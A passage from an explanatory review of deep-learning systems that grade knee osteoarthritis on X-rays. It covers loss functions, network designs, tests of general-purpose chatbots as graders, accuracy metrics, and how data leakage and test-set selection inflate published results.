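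In a later experiment, reported in a 2019 preprint by Tiulpin and Saarakkala, two networks that started from ImageNet weights both reached a kappa of 0.81 for the KL grade, while the same designs reached 0.78 and 0.77 from random weights. The networks also scored individual signs of osteoarthritis. Pretraining helped with osteophytes but made no difference to joint space narrowing. For osteophytes on the inner side of the shin bone, for example, one network's kappa was 0.78 with pretraining and 0.70 without. A gap between two bones may be simple enough to learn from knee X-rays alone, whereas a small spur may call for finer filters that take more images to learn.

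The size of the network mattered much less. Designs with 18, 34 and 50 layers all reached 0.81.

### Deciding what a wrong answer costs

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. The computer adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers it. The standard choice for sorting images into categories combines two formulas. The network's last layer gives a raw score z for each grade, and the softmax function turns the five scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

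pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ [exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄)]

Cross-entropy then takes the probability that the network gave to the reader's grade:

Loss = −ln(p of the reader's grade)

Suppose the woman's film produces raw scores of 0.51, 2.64, 2.59, 1.20 and 0. Softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.05, 0.42, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.03 for grades 0 to 4. If the reader gave the knee grade 2, the loss is −ln(0.40) = 0.92. Training then raises the score for grade 2 and lowers the other four, each in proportion to the difference between its probability and its label (1 for the reader's grade, 0 for the rest). If 70% of similar-looking knees are labeled grade 2, the increases and decreases in that grade's score balance when its probability reaches 0.7.

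Cross-entropy ignores the order of the grades. Suppose a network gives a healthy knee a 0.2 probability of being grade 0 and a 0.8 probability of being grade 1. The loss is 1.61. If the network puts the 0.8 on grade 4 instead, the loss is the same, although mistaking a healthy knee for a severely arthritic one is a far worse error.

Antony and colleagues argued that the grade should be treated as a quantity, because the disease progresses continuously and the five steps are a convenience. They had the network output a single number and used the squared difference from the reader's grade as the loss, the same penalty that quadratic kappa uses. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes equal steps between grades. Grade 1 means "doubtful", and nothing in the criteria places it halfway between a healthy knee and a definite spur. If readers split evenly between 0 and 2 on some kind of knee,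 the network learns to predict 1, even though no reader gave that grade.

An ordinal loss respects the order without assuming equal steps. It replaces the choice among five grades with four yes-or-no questions: is the knee above grade 0, above grade 1, above grade 2, above grade 3? Write qₖ for the probability of "above grade k", and let tₖ be 1 if the reader's grade is above k and 0 otherwise. The loss adds up the cross-entropy for the four answers:

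Loss = −Σ [tₖ ln(qₖ) + (1 − tₖ) ln(1 − qₖ)], for k = 0, 1, 2, 3

The four probabilities for the woman's knee are 0.95, 0.53, 0.13 and 0.03. The table shows the loss under each formula for every grade a reader might have given it.

| Reader's grade | Cross-entropy | Ordinal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| 4 | 3.51 | 6.23 |

For these probabilities, cross-entropy is lowest for grade 1, the most likely single grade, but the ordinal loss is lowest for grade 2, because the probability of a grade above 1 is 0.53. A program that shows the doctor only the most likely grade would show grade 1, which is below the usual threshold for osteoarthritis (grade 2), even though it calculated a probability of 0.53 that the knee meets that threshold.

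Grade 1 and grade 2 are both reasonable answers. Reporting grade 1 gives the best chance of an exact match, 0.42 against 0.40 for grade 2. Reporting grade 2 gives a smaller expected squared error, 0.84 against 1.12, so it suits a developer who wants a high quadratic kappa. The probability-weighted average of the five grades is 1.64, which also rounds to 2. A doctor would learn more from the five probabilities than from any of these single answers.

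Four separate outputs can also contradict one another, for example by giving a knee a higher chance of being above grade 2 than above grade 1. CORAL, a common remedy, computes one severity score and compares it with four thresholds, so the answers always stay in order. Irfan and colleagues kept the five probabilities but spread each label across neighbouring grades. With the usual bell-curve formula and their setting, a label of grade 2 becomes roughly 0.79 for grade 2 and 0.11 each for grades 1 and 3, so the network is penalised less for giving some probability to a neighbouring grade.

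The evidence that order-aware training gives better grades is weaker than Antony and colleagues' comparison suggests. They reported 59.6% accuracy for their single-number network, with its predictions rounded to whole grades, while the classification network they compared it with found, on average, only 44% of the knees of each grade. But a simple classifier using features from their fine-tuned network had already reached 57.6% accuracy, so most of the apparent gain came from comparing against a weak classifier.

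Kondal and colleagues ran the same comparison with a newer network, and their classifier correctly identified only 1% of grade 1 knees. A result that poor suggests that something besides the loss had gone wrong. After further training on X-rays from an Indian hospital, 87% of the single-number model's errors fell on a neighbouring grade, compared with 68% for the classifier. One would expect this kind of improvement from a loss that penalises large errors, and it may be the more reliable finding.

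### One set of filters for both sides of the joint

In 2017 Antony's group published a follow-up that pooled X-rays from OAI and MOST and used a custom loss function. Tiulpin and colleagues rebuilt the follow-up's network for comparison, then tried to improve on it by building some knowledge of anatomy into the design.

This network is designed to look where a human reader looks, at the edges of the joint and the gap between the bones. From the 300-pixel image, the program cuts two patches of 128 by 128 pixels, one from the outer side of the knee and one from the inner side. Each covers about 55 mm of the knee. The program flips the inner patch left to right so that the edge of the joint, where spurs grow, is on the same side in both patches.

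Each patch then goes through a branch of five convolutional layers. The two branches share their weights, so the network applies one set of filters to both patches. This design is called a Siamese network. Siamese networks usually compare two images, such as two signatures, but here the branches describe the two halves of one knee. Tiulpin and colleagues assumed only that a spur or a narrowed gap looks much the same on either side once one side has been flipped, so the halves need not be equally worn. Sharing the filters roughly halves the number of weights in the branches and gives each filter two patches per knee to learn from.

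At the end of each branch, the network averages each filter's response over the whole patch. It joins the two sets of averages into one list, which a final layer turns into five raw scores. Because the list keeps the two sides separate, the final layer can learn that severe narrowing on one side is enough for a high grade.

The team trained the network three times on 18,376 MOST images, each time from different random starting weights, and kept the version from each run that scored best on a validation set of 2,957 OAI images. To grade a knee, the system adds the raw scores of the three networks and applies softmax to the total. Combining networks into an ensemble like this cancels some of their individual errors.

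Adding scores also makes the prediction more confident. If all three networks gave the woman's knee the scores above, adding them would raise the probability of grade 1 from 0.42 to 0.53 and lower the probability of grade 2 or higher from 0.53 to 0.47, which is below one half even though the networks agree completely. Averaging the scores would leave the probabilities unchanged.

Tiulpin and colleagues tested the system on 5,960 OAI knees from 3,000 people. Quadratic kappa was 0.83, and the AUC for detecting grade 2 or higher was 0.93. Their reported accuracy of 66.7% is the average of the five grades' separate accuracies, so the 196 grade 4 knees count as much towards it as the 2,348 grade 0 knees. Tiulpin and Saarakkala call this balanced accuracy, but other papers often quote the figure as if it were exact accuracy.

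An ordinary network did just as well. The team also fine-tuned a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer design pretrained on ImageNet.

| | Two-branch ensemble | Fine-tuned ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic kappa | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| Mean squared error | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Grade 2 knees graded correctly | 52% | 48% |

Tiulpin and colleagues describe combining three networks only for their own two-branch design, so a single ResNet-34 may have matched the three combined. They preferred the two-branch network partly because its heatmaps highlighted the joint margins. Its anatomical design improved the scores very little. Each system misgraded about half of the grade 2 knees, and grade 2 is the lowest grade defined as osteoarthritis.

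### Grades that a doctor can check

When the program reports just "grade 3", a doctor can check only the overall judgement. If it also reported moderate narrowing on the inner side of the joint and a spur on the outer edge of the shin bone, she could look for both on the X-ray.

Tiulpin and Saarakkala built a network with shared convolutional layers followed by seven separate final layers. One gives the KL grade, and the other six give the OARSI scores for osteophytes and joint space narrowing. The final system averages the outputs of two different 50-layer networks. They trained it on 19,704 OAI knees and tested it on 11,743 from MOST. Kappa for the KL grade was 0.82, and the table shows kappa for the separate signs.

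| Sign | Outer half of the joint | Inner half of the joint |
|---|---|---|
| Osteophytes on the thigh bone | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Osteophytes on the shin bone | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Joint space narrowing | 0.94 | 0.90 |

These figures are high, but 90% of the test knees had no narrowing in the outer half, and the network's accuracy there was 79% when averaged over the four scores. Results were also weaker on knees without severe disease, which Tiulpin and Saarakkala name as the main limitation of their work. They left out sclerosis because too few images had a usable score for it.

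Yoon, Yon and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a novel deep learning-based software developed for automatic feature extraction*, describe a Korean program called MediAI-OA that measures the gap instead of scoring it. The software outlines the joint space, finds its narrowest width on each side, and divides that by the width of the shin bone to allow for people of different sizes. It then compares the result with the median for grade 0 knees:

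Narrowing rate = 100 × (1 − patient's ratio ÷ median ratio in grade 0 knees)

If the patient's narrowest gap is 3% of the width of her shin bone and the median is 6%, the narrowing rate is 50%. If the bones touch, the rate is 100%. The program also marks whether it finds an osteophyte at each of four sites. Yoon and colleagues point out that a doctor could use the gap measurement to follow a patient from year to year, since a gap can shrink considerably within one KL grade.

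MediAI-OA's developers tested it on 400 films from 102 patients at their own hospital. It gave the right grade in 83% of cases, with a kappa of 0.768. These figures cannot be compared with five-grade results because the program combines grades 0 and 1, which are the hardest neighboring grades to tell apart. It caught all 238 knees of grade 2 or higher, but wrongly classified about 32 of the 162 knees below grade 2 as having osteoarthritis. It was least reliable for osteophytes on the outer side of the thigh bone, with 69% accuracy.

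The narrowing measurements are rough. Yoon and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.067 for the narrowing rate. If that is on a scale from 0 to 1, as the errors in the raw widths imply, the typical error is about 26 percentage points. An error that size could make a knee with 25% narrowing look like one with 50%, the level at which Yoon's readers raised the grade from 2 to 3. A ten-point change between two visits would then be too small to mean much.

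In both systems, the network predicts the KL grade alongside the signs and does not derive it from them, so the two can contradict each other. The program may, for example, report grade 3 and no narrowing anywhere. A doctor can treat such a contradiction as a warning, but agreement between the grade and the signs does not show that the network based the grade on them.

Irfan and colleagues tried to base the grade on three signs of osteoarthritis: narrowing, osteophytes and sclerosis. Their system measures each sign with a separate network and condenses the results into 50 numbers. One version feeds only those numbers to a classifier built from decision trees, so a reader can trace every grade back to the measurements. It graded 54% of knees correctly, with a quadratic kappa of 0.63. The version they recommend for use gives a large convolutional network both the 50 numbers and the image. It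 did much better, with 66% of knees graded correctly and a kappa of 0.84, but its grades can't be fully traced to the measurements because the network also works directly on the pixels.

The better version did depend on the joint space measurements. When it was run again with them set to zero, it recognised 19% of grade 3 knees instead of 76%, and none of the grade 4 knees instead of 88%. The test doesn't show whether a network trained on the image alone would have scored just as well, but it might have, judging by the kappas of ordinary image-only networks.

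Removing the osteophyte or sclerosis measurements changed kappa by less than 0.01. Poor osteophyte measurements are a likelier explanation for the dominance of the joint space than the one Irfan and colleagues give, that it matches the logic of the KL scale. The original criteria make a definite osteophyte the mark of grade 2 and allow a normal joint space. The osteophyte measurements had an average kappa of 0.38, and on the outer thigh bone it was 0.10. Two specialists had labelled only 400 to 500 images for each sign, while Tiulpin and Saarakkala had scores for nearly 20,000 knees.

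### Designs of 2025 and 2026

Alkhatatbeh and colleagues describe a move from plain classification towards ordinal losses, several streams of input, and labels spread over neighbouring grades. Recent networks also differ in how they combine information from across the image.

A spur is a few pixels across, while the loss of the whole gap is visible even at low resolution. An ordinary network passes only its last, coarsest maps to the final layer, and a tiny spur may have blurred away by then. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Kellgren–Lawrence grading of knee osteoarthritis*, merged the fine maps from early layers with the coarse ones from later layers. They added attention, which gives more weight to some parts of the image or some filters, depending on the image. They also trained the network partly to imitate a second, "teacher" network. It graded 72.6% of 1,500 validation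 images correctly and beat four standard networks, including ResNet-50. Since the three changes were made together, the gain can't be credited to any one of them.

Other teams have replaced convolution with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and computes how strongly each should influence every other, so it can relate the two sides of the joint from the first layer. *VL-OrdinalFormer* (2026) combines such a network with the CORAL thresholds and with CLIP, an existing model trained to match pictures with written descriptions, to tie the image features to phrases about the signs of arthritis. *Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Grading Using Contrastive Learning Image Pre-Training* also builds on image-and-text training.

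Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically integrated multi-modal transformer framework with cross-modal gated fusion and clinical nomogram*, gave a transformer patients' clinical data along with their X-rays, using 2,703 X-rays from three medical centres. The clinical data can bring the model's grades closer to readers' grades, because older patients are more likely to have a high grade. But the output then no longer describes the X-ray alone, as a KL grade is supposed to, and a doctor who combines it with the patient's age and history would count those facts twice.

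Labels are expensive, so some researchers pretrain on X-rays that nobody has graded. In self-supervised learning, the network first trains on a task that needs no labels, such as recognising that two altered copies come from the same film. *Self-Supervised Learning for Knee Osteoarthritis* (2026) compared such networks on KL grading and on predicting whether a knee would get worse within four years. Its subtitle is "Diagnostic Limitations and Prognostic Value of Hospital Data", so unlabelled hospital films seem to help more with forecasting than with grading, where ImageNet weights already give a good start.

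None of this has brought a clear jump in accuracy. Irfan and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.84 in 2026, almost the same as the 0.83 that a fine-tuned ResNet-34 reached in 2018, though on different test images. The readers' inconsistent labels probably limit accuracy more than the networks do.

### General-purpose models as graders

A doctor or patient can also upload a knee X-ray to a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT and ask for a grade. These models accept both images and text, but their developers did not build them for this task.

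In *Comparative evaluation of GPT-4.0, Claude 4, and MedGEMMA*, Caferri, Venerito and colleagues (2025) tested the three models on 100 X-rays, 20 from each grade. On this set, random guessing would give the exact grade 20% of the time, and always answering "grade 2" would be within one grade 60% of the time.

| | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 26% | 63% |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 21% | 58% |
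| MedGemma (Google, for medical use) | 21% | 58% |
| Always answering "grade 2" | 20% | 60% |

With only 100 images, even GPT-4o's 26% could be due to chance. All three models tended to grade moderate and severe knees too low.

GPT-4o made the opposite error when the question was simpler. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Diagnose Knee Osteoarthritis?*, Tandon, Chetla and colleagues (2025) showed it 500 normal knees and 500 with osteoarthritis and asked whether each was normal or arthritic. It recognised 95% of the arthritic knees but also called 89% of the normal ones arthritic, so its overall accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. The two studies suggest that the model's answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question and only weakly on the knee.

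Other tests gave somewhat better results. *Interobserver Reliability of the Kellgren-Lawrence Classification in Knee Osteoarthritis* (Sayar, Boz and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the consensus of four orthopaedic surgeons on 100 X-rays of people aged 65 and over. Quadratic kappa was 0.48 for ChatGPT and 0.56 for Gemini, while the surgeons averaged 0.78 with one another. Quadratic kappa penalises small errors only lightly, so the models may still have matched the consensus grade exactly on few X-rays. The review *Artificial intelligence fails to outperform orthopaedic surgeons* summarises a study by Zhu and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 graded 35% of 117 X-rays correctly and senior surgeons more than 80%.

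A general-purpose model can look far more capable when a person has already read the X-ray. Li (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash interview records and written imaging reports for 111 patients, and its KL grades agreed well with a rheumatologist's. The radiologist who wrote each report had already interpreted the images, so the result applies to summarising text, not to reading X-rays.

The published tests of KL grading also lag behind the models. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude 4 from 2025. Researchers have started to test later versions on related tasks. *Performance of multimodal large language models* (2026) covers ChatGPT 5.2 and four other models on X-rays of bone tumours. A newer model may well grade knees better than GPT-4o did, but a hospital would have to measure that itself before using one. A fine-tuned ResNet-34 already has a published kappa of 0.83 on several thousand knees, and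 it is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

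## How accuracy is measured and how it becomes inflated

*Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis* (Rani, Rout and colleagues, 2026) found published accuracies ranging from 61% to 98%. Differences in network quality account for only part of this range. Accuracy also depends on which score the developers report, how common each grade is among the test images, and whether the training data included images of the test patients.

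### What each score leaves out

Exact accuracy is the share of knees for which a network's grade matches the reference grade. It mostly measures performance on the common grades. Many developers use a public release of 8,260 OAI knee images, two from each of 4,130 participants, in which 39% of knees are grade 0. A program that graded every knee 0 would have an exact accuracy of 39% on these images. Like simple agreement between readers, exact accuracy also ignores the size of an error.

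Balanced accuracy is the average of the five grades' separate accuracies. The program that always answers "grade 0" gets 100% on one grade and 0% on the other four, so its balanced accuracy is 20%. The drawback is that a few knees can change the score a lot. Grade 0 knees outnumber grade 4 knees by thirteen to one in the public release, so each grade 4 knee counts thirteen times as much as a grade 0 knee. *KneeFS-Net* (Alam, Mahi and colleagues, 2026) tested a small network on 826 knees from this release. The network graded 70.3% of them correctly, but its balanced accuracy was 76.3%, partly because it recognised all of the 25 or so grade 4 knees.

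An average can also hide very poor performance on one grade. Lee and colleagues' four-network system scored 75.7% on MOST, averaged over grades, but Alkhatatbeh and colleagues point out that it recognised only 43% of grade 1 knees.

Mean absolute error is the average distance, in grades, between the network's answer and the reference grade:

Mean absolute error = sum of |network's grade − reference grade| ÷ number of knees

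A network that is off by one grade on 30 knees in 100 has a mean absolute error of 0.30. A network that is off by three grades on 10 knees in 100 has the same error, though its mistakes are much more dangerous. Mean absolute error also doesn't distinguish between grades that are too high and grades that are too low. Alam's network graded 14.4% of knees too low and 12.5% too high. A network that made only errors of the second kind could have the same mean absolute error but wrongly diagnose arthritis in many more healthy people.

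| Score on the public OAI release | Always answering "grade 0" | Alam and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 39% | 70.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 20% | 76.3% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.22 | 0.325 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0 | 0.863 |

Developers often also report an AUC for detecting grade 2 or higher, which is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen knee of grade 2 or above a higher score than a randomly chosen knee of grade 0 or 1. This AUC tends to be high because many of the pairs are easy, such as a grade 4 knee and a grade 0 knee. It is also not affected by confusion between grades 0 and 1, or among grades 2, 3 and 4. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.981 on OAI knees but gave 30% of the same knees the wrong grade.

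AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. If a network halved every probability it reported, its AUC would stay the same, but far fewer knees would pass a 50% cut-off. Someone has to choose a cut-off before a clinic can use the network. In *Can Additional Patient Information Improve the Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning*, a network with one cut-off recognised 94.0% of the grade 1 knees in a test set of 516, but also flagged half of the other knees as grade 1. With a stricter cut-off, it flagged only a fifth of the other knees but recognised 58.1% of the grade 1 knees.

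### Kappa and the mix of grades

Quadratic kappa is the usual headline figure, but its correction for chance depends on which grades are in the sample. Two readers who agree exactly on 70% of knees and otherwise differ by one grade have a kappa of 0.925 when all five grades are equally common, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose that the same readers now grade only knees of grades 0 and 1, half of each, and again agree on 70%. Their observed mean squared difference is still 0.30. Readers guessing at random would now match on half the knees and differ by one grade on the other half, so the chance figure falls from 4 to 0.50:

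Kappa = 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40

The readers are no worse than before. The sample simply leaves less room for chance disagreement, so the same mistakes weigh more.

The effect appeared when Alam and colleagues ran their OAI-trained network, unchanged, on 271 knees from a hospital in Dhaka. Most of the knees were at the mild end of the scale, and only five were grade 4.

| | OAI test knees | Dhaka hospital knees |
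|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 70.3% | 67.9% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.325 | 0.339 |
| Mean squared difference from the reference grade | about 0.38 | about 0.38 |
| Mean squared difference expected by chance | about 2.8 | about 2.0 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.863 | 0.803 |

The squared differences in the table are calculated from the published error rates and grade counts, assuming that the larger errors were of two grades and that the network used each grade about as often as the radiologists did. Under these assumptions, the network's errors were the same size in both places, and a Dhaka sample with OAI's mix of grades would have given a kappa of about 0.87. Comparing only the two kappas would therefore lead a reader to conclude that the network had got worse.

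The mix of grades in the test set can also inflate kappa. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues report the same mean absolute error, 0.313, on OAI and on their Guangzhou films, but kappa was 0.881 on OAI and 0.916 on the Guangzhou films. Grade 4 knees made up 3% of the OAI set and 17% of the Guangzhou set. Kappas from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both papers used the same test images or published the full table of predicted grades against reference grades.

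### Errors of one grade, and merged grades

Most of a good network's errors are off by one grade, and developers tend to treat these as minor. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues report that 97% of their network's errors were of this kind and call them less clinically critical. That is reasonable for confusion between grades 0 and 1, which rarely changes treatment, but much less so between grades 2 and 3, the usual threshold for a knee replacement, as Irfan and colleagues point out. Kappa and mean absolute error penalize both mistakes equally.

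A network can have a good overall score and still make many errors at one grade, as Alam and colleagues' results on a second Bangladeshi set of 1,000 knees show. After further training that included local films, their network came within one grade of the radiologists' consensus on 997 knees. But it called 108 knees grade 3, and the radiologists had given 47 of these a different grade. All 47 must have been below grade 3, because the network correctly identified all 23 grade 4 knees. If a hospital had used the network's grades to decide who qualified for surgery, more than four in ten of the grade 3 results would have been false alarms. A developer whose network will inform that decision should report sensitivity and specificity at grade 3 as well as the overall scores.

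Merging grades 0 and 1 raises accuracy without improving the network. Alam's published percentages imply that, among the 826 OAI test knees, the network graded roughly 50 grade 1 knees as 0 and roughly 70 grade 0 knees as 1. Merging the two grades would have removed these roughly 120 errors and raised exact accuracy from 70% to about 85%.

Alkhatatbeh and colleagues found a similar jump in accuracy, from 70.3% to 81.8%, when they trained a separate four-category version of their network. That version had a lower quadratic kappa (0.853 against 0.881), which is consistent with the effect of grade mix, since a shorter scale leaves less room for chance disagreement.

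Merging the two grades is sensible when the question is only whether a knee has osteoarthritis. *Knee Osteoarthritis Detection and Severity Classification Using Residual Neural Networks* merges them for that purpose, then grades the arthritic knees in a second step. But it is misleading to compare a four-category accuracy, such as MediAI-OA's 83%, with a five-category one.

### What 19 studies found together

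In *The value of deep learning-based X-ray techniques*, Zhao, Ou and colleagues (2024) pooled 19 studies published up to July 2023, with 62,158 images. For each grade they estimated sensitivity, the share of knees with that reference grade that the networks identified correctly.

| Reference grade | Pooled sensitivity | 95% confidence interval | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 80.0–92.3% | Grade 1 (8%) |
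| 1 | 64.0% | 51.8–75.4% | Grade 0 (20%) |
| 2 | 75.0% | 66.0–83.1% | Grade 1 (10%) |
| 3 | 84.8% | 78.3–90.3% | Grade 2 (8%) |
| 4 | 90.3% | 85.4–94.4% | Grade 3 (8%) |

The networks do worst on grade 1, as expected from its vague definition. They classified 20% of grade 1 knees as healthy and 11% as grade 2, which would count as osteoarthritis. Sensitivity also doesn't measure how often a grade 1 classification is correct. Alam and colleagues' network identified 59.9% of grade 1 knees, but only 41.6% of the knees it classified as grade 1 had that reference grade.

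These pooled figures are probably too high for new patients. They imply an exact accuracy of about 79% for the mix of grades in the public OAI release, but networks reach about 70% on that release when no patient appears in both the training and test data.

Study design is part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues class 15 of the 19 studies as case-control, meaning that they recruited people with and without the disease separately. Such samples often contain fewer doubtful cases than a clinic would see. Zhao and colleagues accept that this could bias the results but argue that automated grading limits the bias. That argument isn't convincing, because automation does not change which knees are in the test set.

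The studies are also not fully independent. Judging by the grade counts in Zhao's table, seven of the 19 used the same public OAI release or a larger version of it, so the total of 62,158 images counts many knees several times. Results varied widely between studies, and Zhao and colleagues could not determine why. They required each study to have a separate validation or test set, but their table describes most of the splits only as random, so it is unclear whether images from the same patients were used for both training and evaluation.

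### How test patients get into the training data

Data leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the model during training. In this field, the most common source is the patient's other knee. A patient's left and right knees have similar bones, and on an OAI film they also share one exposure, because a single X-ray shows both. If a developer picks 80% of the knee images at random for training, the partner of any test knee has an 80% chance of being among them. A large network can memorise what that patient's bones look like, together with the grade, and then give the test knee the same grade without assessing the joint. It will be right whenever the two knees have the same grade. The network can't do this for a new patient at a clinic, who has no knee in the training set.

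Repeat visits make the overlap almost certain. The full OAI collection has nearly ten images per participant. If a developer splits it at random and again uses 80% for training, the chance that none of the other nine images from a test image's participant lands in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Some of those images show the same knee a year earlier or later. Rani and colleagues describe three ways to avoid the overlap: using only the first visit, using one knee per person, or assigning whole patients to one side of the split.

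Near-duplicate images can leak between the training and test sets even when each patient has only one film. Augmentation creates such images, so developers should apply it after the split and only to the training images. *MedKnee* expanded its dataset to 5,000 images before dividing it into training, validation and test sets, so an altered copy of a training image could have ended up in the test set.

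A popular dataset may have a similar problem. Several studies use a version of the public OAI release with 9,786 images instead of 8,260. *An Adaptive Early Stopping Technique for DenseNet169-Based Knee Osteoarthritis Detection Model* uses a set of 1,526 images whose count in every grade equals the difference between the two versions. These extra images may be second copies of the release's test knees. Each grade has slightly fewer of them than test knees (604 against 639 at grade 0, and 44 against 51 at grade 4), as would happen if a program had cropped the test knees again and missed a few. If so, randomly splitting all 9,786 images would put many of the same knees in both the training and test sets.

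Developers can also leak test information by using test scores to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a team builds 250 versions of a network, all of them truly 75% accurate, and scores each on the same 1,656 test images. Chance alone would spread the scores with a standard deviation of about one point. If the versions made unrelated errors, the best would score about 78%, so reporting only that score would overstate the network's accuracy by about three points. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* (2022), a study of retinal scans, lists data normalisation as another source of leakage, for example when a developer calculates the average brightness from all the images, including the test images.

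### Pi and colleagues' 76.9%

Pi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble deep-learning networks for automated osteoarthritis grading in knee X-ray images*, reported one of the highest five-grade accuracies on the public release. They took eight standard networks pretrained on ImageNet, tried each at twelve image sizes, and combined the networks' predictions by voting. The best combination used six networks and graded 76.93% of 1,656 test knees correctly.

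Pi and colleagues divided their images into five parts and held out each part in turn while training on the rest, a method called cross-validation. They balanced the grades across the parts but do not mention keeping a patient's two knees together, so most knees in each held-out part probably had their partner in the training data. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues list the study as having used image-level cross-validation and suggest that leakage inflated results of this kind.

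But the 76.93% came from the release's own test set, which Pi and colleagues kept out of training, rather than from those parts. That set may share patients with the training images, depending on how the people who made the release divided it. According to Zhao and colleagues' table, the 2019 study behind the release split 4,130 films, each showing both knees of one participant. If the release kept that division, both knees of every test patient are in the test set, and leakage between left and right knees cannot explain the 76.93%.

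Choosing a model on the test set is a more likely problem. Pi and colleagues compared every combination of the eight networks and reported the best one. Its sensitivities correspond to whole numbers of knees in the test set (117 of 296 at grade 1, for instance), so the researchers appear to have chosen this combination using the same images they scored it on. The effect was probably small, since the ensemble of all eight networks had already reached 76.33% accuracy.

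The table compares their results with three studies that split OAI by patient. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues quote the figure for Thomas and colleagues, who used 40,280 OAI images.

| Study | Images of one patient kept together? | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pi and colleagues, single networks, 224-pixel images | Not in cross-validation, possibly in the test set | 69–72% |
| Pi and colleagues, best ensemble | Not in cross-validation, possibly in the test set | 76.9% |
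| Thomas and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | 71.0% |
| Alkhatatbeh and colleagues | Yes | 70.3% |
| Alam and colleagues | Yes | 70.3% |

Pi's single networks did about as well as the networks in the patient-level studies, so most of the extra five to seven points seems to come from voting and larger images. Those gains did not extend to grade 1 knees, the hardest to grade. The final ensemble's exact accuracy was two points higher than that of the best ensemble at the original image size, but it recognised 39.5% of grade 1 knees, compared with 43.6%.

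To split the public release by patient, researchers have to infer from the file names which images belong to the same person. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues removed the final L or R from each name and treated the rest as the patient's number. *AGE-Net* (2026) also describes a patient-level split of 4,130 OAI participants. Yepez Chafla and Villacreses Martínez (2026), in *KneeAI Reproducibility Package for Uncertainty-Aware Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Assessment*, also grouped the images by file name, but caution that the names are only a substitute for verified patient identifiers.

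### How much does leakage add?

Alkhatatbeh and colleagues write that studies reporting accuracies above 75–80% without a patient-level split probably overestimate performance by 10 to 20 percentage points. They did not measure this themselves, but cite *Exploring the Efficacy of Base Data Augmentation Methods* (2023), a paper about augmenting knee X-rays. Their own example does not fit the claim well, since Pi's ensemble and their own network differ by less than seven points.

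Measuring the inflation would require training the same network on the same films with both kinds of split, and no published knee study appears to have done this. Researchers have done it for brain scans. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 studies, including one in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% once the researchers validated the model properly. In the review, studies that confirmed a split by patient reported accuracies of 66–90%, and studies with a high risk of leakage reported 95–99%. This comparison across studies is weaker evidence than the 28-point drop within a single study, because the groups also differed in data and methods.

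*Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an experiment in which Yağış and colleagues divided slices of brain scans at random between training and test sets, which inflated test accuracy by 29% to 55% across four datasets.

These figures probably overstate the inflation for knees. A brain scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices are nearly identical, so a random split puts close copies of almost every test image into the training set. In the 8,260-image release, each test knee has at most one related image, that of the opposite knee, which may have a different grade. The inflation there may be only a few points, judging by Pi's single networks. A random split of the whole OAI collection, which includes repeat visits, would be much more like the brain scans, as would a dataset that contains two copies of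 the same images. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* found that one public collection of retinal scans came with a ready-made split in which training and test sets overlapped by 92%.

Splitting by patient does not guarantee a believable score either. In *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning*, Raza, Abbas and Hanif (2026) used the 9,786-image version, kept each patient's images on one side of the split, searched for duplicates, and reported an exact accuracy of 93.9%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 91.1% on their split. Alam and colleagues also split OAI by patient, and their ResNet-50 scored 68.2%. A 23-point gap between models of the same design on images from one cohort is hard to explain unless something was wrong with the data or the scoring. If the extra 1,526 images are re-cropped copies, Raza's search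 may have missed them, because it looked for almost identical images. The paper also gives Pi's accuracy as 92.6%, so its other numbers should be checked.

Repeating the eye study's design with knees would settle the question. The study compared a model trained after splitting the images at random with one trained after splitting them by patient. It scored both on the same two groups of test images, one from patients whose other eye had been available for training and one from patients neither model had seen. Knees also come in pairs, and the file names in the public release show which knees belong to the same person.

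## Testing at hospitals the model has not seen

In an internal test, developers score a network on patients held back from training, whose images come from the same source as the training data. Even without leakage, the result only predicts performance on similar patients, X-rayed and graded in the same way. An external test uses data from a source that was not used to build or choose the model. Before release, it is the closest a developer can get to testing the software at a new hospital, with its own machines, patients and readers. Distribution shift is the difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

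### What changes from one site to another

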